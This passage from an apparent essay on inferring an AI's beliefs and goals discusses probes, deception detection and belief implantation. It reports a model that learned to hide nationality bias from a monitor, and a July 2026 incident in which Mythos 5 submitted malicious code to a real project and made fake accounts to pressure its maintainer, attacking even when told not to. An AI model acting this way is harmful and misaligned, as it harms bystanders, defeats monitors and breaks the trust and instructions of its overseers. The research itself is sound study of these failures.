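No bet can distinguish the machines, but an engineer who opens them can. If the engineer overwrites the probability of survival with 0.9 in both A and B, the two will value some bets differently from each other. The second view therefore seems right about A and B, since each has a definite belief that its bets do not determine. C has no separate probability to overwrite. Neither its behavior nor its internals determine how much of each product is belief and how much is utility, so the first view seems right about C. A policy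 alone cannot show whether the machine that produced it stores a separate probability.

Some systems have even less internal structure that could settle what they believe or want. Smith and colleagues consider a language model that is just an enormous table of stored replies, like a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined. We might call some of its replies deceptive, but presumably no pattern in how the table is stored would mark them as lies. Their more realistic example is a chess program that often uses discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. Each such move may come from a separate search, without any part of the program representing the tactic. An opponent can still predict the program better by expecting discovered attacks.

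### Are interpretations of internals unique?

Even machine A can be interpreted in more than one way, because a stored number is not inherently a probability. Suppose an observer assumes that the odds of survival the machine believes are four times the odds it stores, and that the stored worths of 10 and 10 stand for 6.25 and 25. The stored even odds then mean 4 to 1, and the 3 to 1 it stores after a good scan means 12 to 1. These are exactly machine B's beliefs, which obey Bayes' rule at every step and explain the same bets.

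The simpler reading requires no conversion, which is a reason to prefer it, but the same kind of reason Lewis gave for taking "green" to mean green. The machine's response to language may also help. If someone tells it that the chance of survival is 90 percent and it stores 0.9, on the simpler reading it has accepted the forecast. On the other reading it believes the odds are 36 to 1, or about 97 percent. An observer who assumes that the machine understands and trusts the forecast will choose the simpler reading, but that assumption is a form of charity.

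Formal work has reached a similar conclusion. McGregor and colleagues describe an earlier approach that interprets a system's internal states as beliefs and requires those beliefs to change consistently with Bayes' rule. Such interpretations exist under relatively weak conditions, and a system can have more than one.

### Evidence from neural networks

The parts of a neural network are not labelled with what they represent, so researchers often rely on probes, which are classifiers of the network's internal activity. Experiments by Arghal and colleagues and by Yamin and colleagues suggest that probes can recover simple beliefs, but in both cases the researchers knew the truth and could check the probes' output against it.

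Researchers have no such answer key for a model's goals, or for beliefs that differ from the truth. Smith and colleagues see this as the main obstacle to detecting strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. To test a detector, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive, and to label an example they must judge what the model believed and wanted. Much of the uncertainty in the behavioral evidence therefore carries over to the internal evidence.

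Researchers can create known examples by training a model on invented documents in which a false claim is true, in the hope that the model will believe the claim. But they must then check whether it does, using the same methods they would use for any other belief. Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues in which this training sometimes failed to implant the belief, especially when the claim was implausible.

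Another source of labels is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Smith and colleagues consider explicit statements of deceptive intent good evidence of that intent in current models, which struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. But a detector tested only on such cases might fail when a model does not write down its intent.

Internal evidence can still settle narrower questions. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications, rewarding it for favoring certain nationalities while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavored applicants more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a reflex without being aware of why. Smith and colleagues expect it was a reflex, because the task was so narrow, but say only further investigation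 could tell. In another case they mention, such an investigation found evidence that a simple mechanism triggered a seemingly complex behavior.

### What does a language model believe?

Language models are harder to interpret than animals. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. Smith and colleagues point out that with a language model, we are often unsure about both its goals and its beliefs.

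A model's apparent beliefs also change easily with its instructions. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When they instead gave it far-fetched roles, such as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, it almost always identified itself as Gemini once they told it that it could stop roleplaying. They conclude that the first instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

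Smith and colleagues report that telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. This is some evidence that Gemini's belief changed, rather than that it was only following instructions. But training could also have taught Gemini to follow plain statements about its identity more strictly than requests to pretend.

Chatbots pose a further difficulty because they do little besides talk. If a person says that a box is empty but keeps checking that nobody has opened it, the checking suggests they believe something is inside. If a chatbot contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement to trust. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying models that also take actions.

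In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation with simulated tools. At the point just before the attack, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

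After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would cause harm and was outside the scope of the test. But even with all 16 edits, it attacked in every sample. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. This result depended partly on the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed clear evidence of a gap between what they said and what they did.

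Several explanations fit this behavior. Mythos 5 may have known that it would cause harm and cared more about completing its task. It may not have thought about harm until someone asked, since only 11 to 57 percent of the attacks, depending on the model, included explicit reasoning about it. Or it may have believed different things in the two settings. While working, it often argued that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant could have the same file.

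Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence supports "motivated reasoning", in which the model wrongly concludes that its approach is acceptable instead of weighing the evidence. They also suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Another possibility is that a model realizes a replay is a simulation. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation.

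A model's answer to a question is an action, so a rationalization of its policy must explain the answer too. The answer follows a history that ends with the question, while the attack follows a history without the question. To treat the answer as a report of what the model believed during the attack, an observer must assume that the model answers honestly and believes the same thing in both cases. If both assumptions held, and Mythos 5 also cared more about avoiding harm than about finishing the task and acted on what it believed and wanted, it would not have attacked. Every rationalization of its behavior must therefore reject at least one of these four assumptions, but the behavior does not show which.
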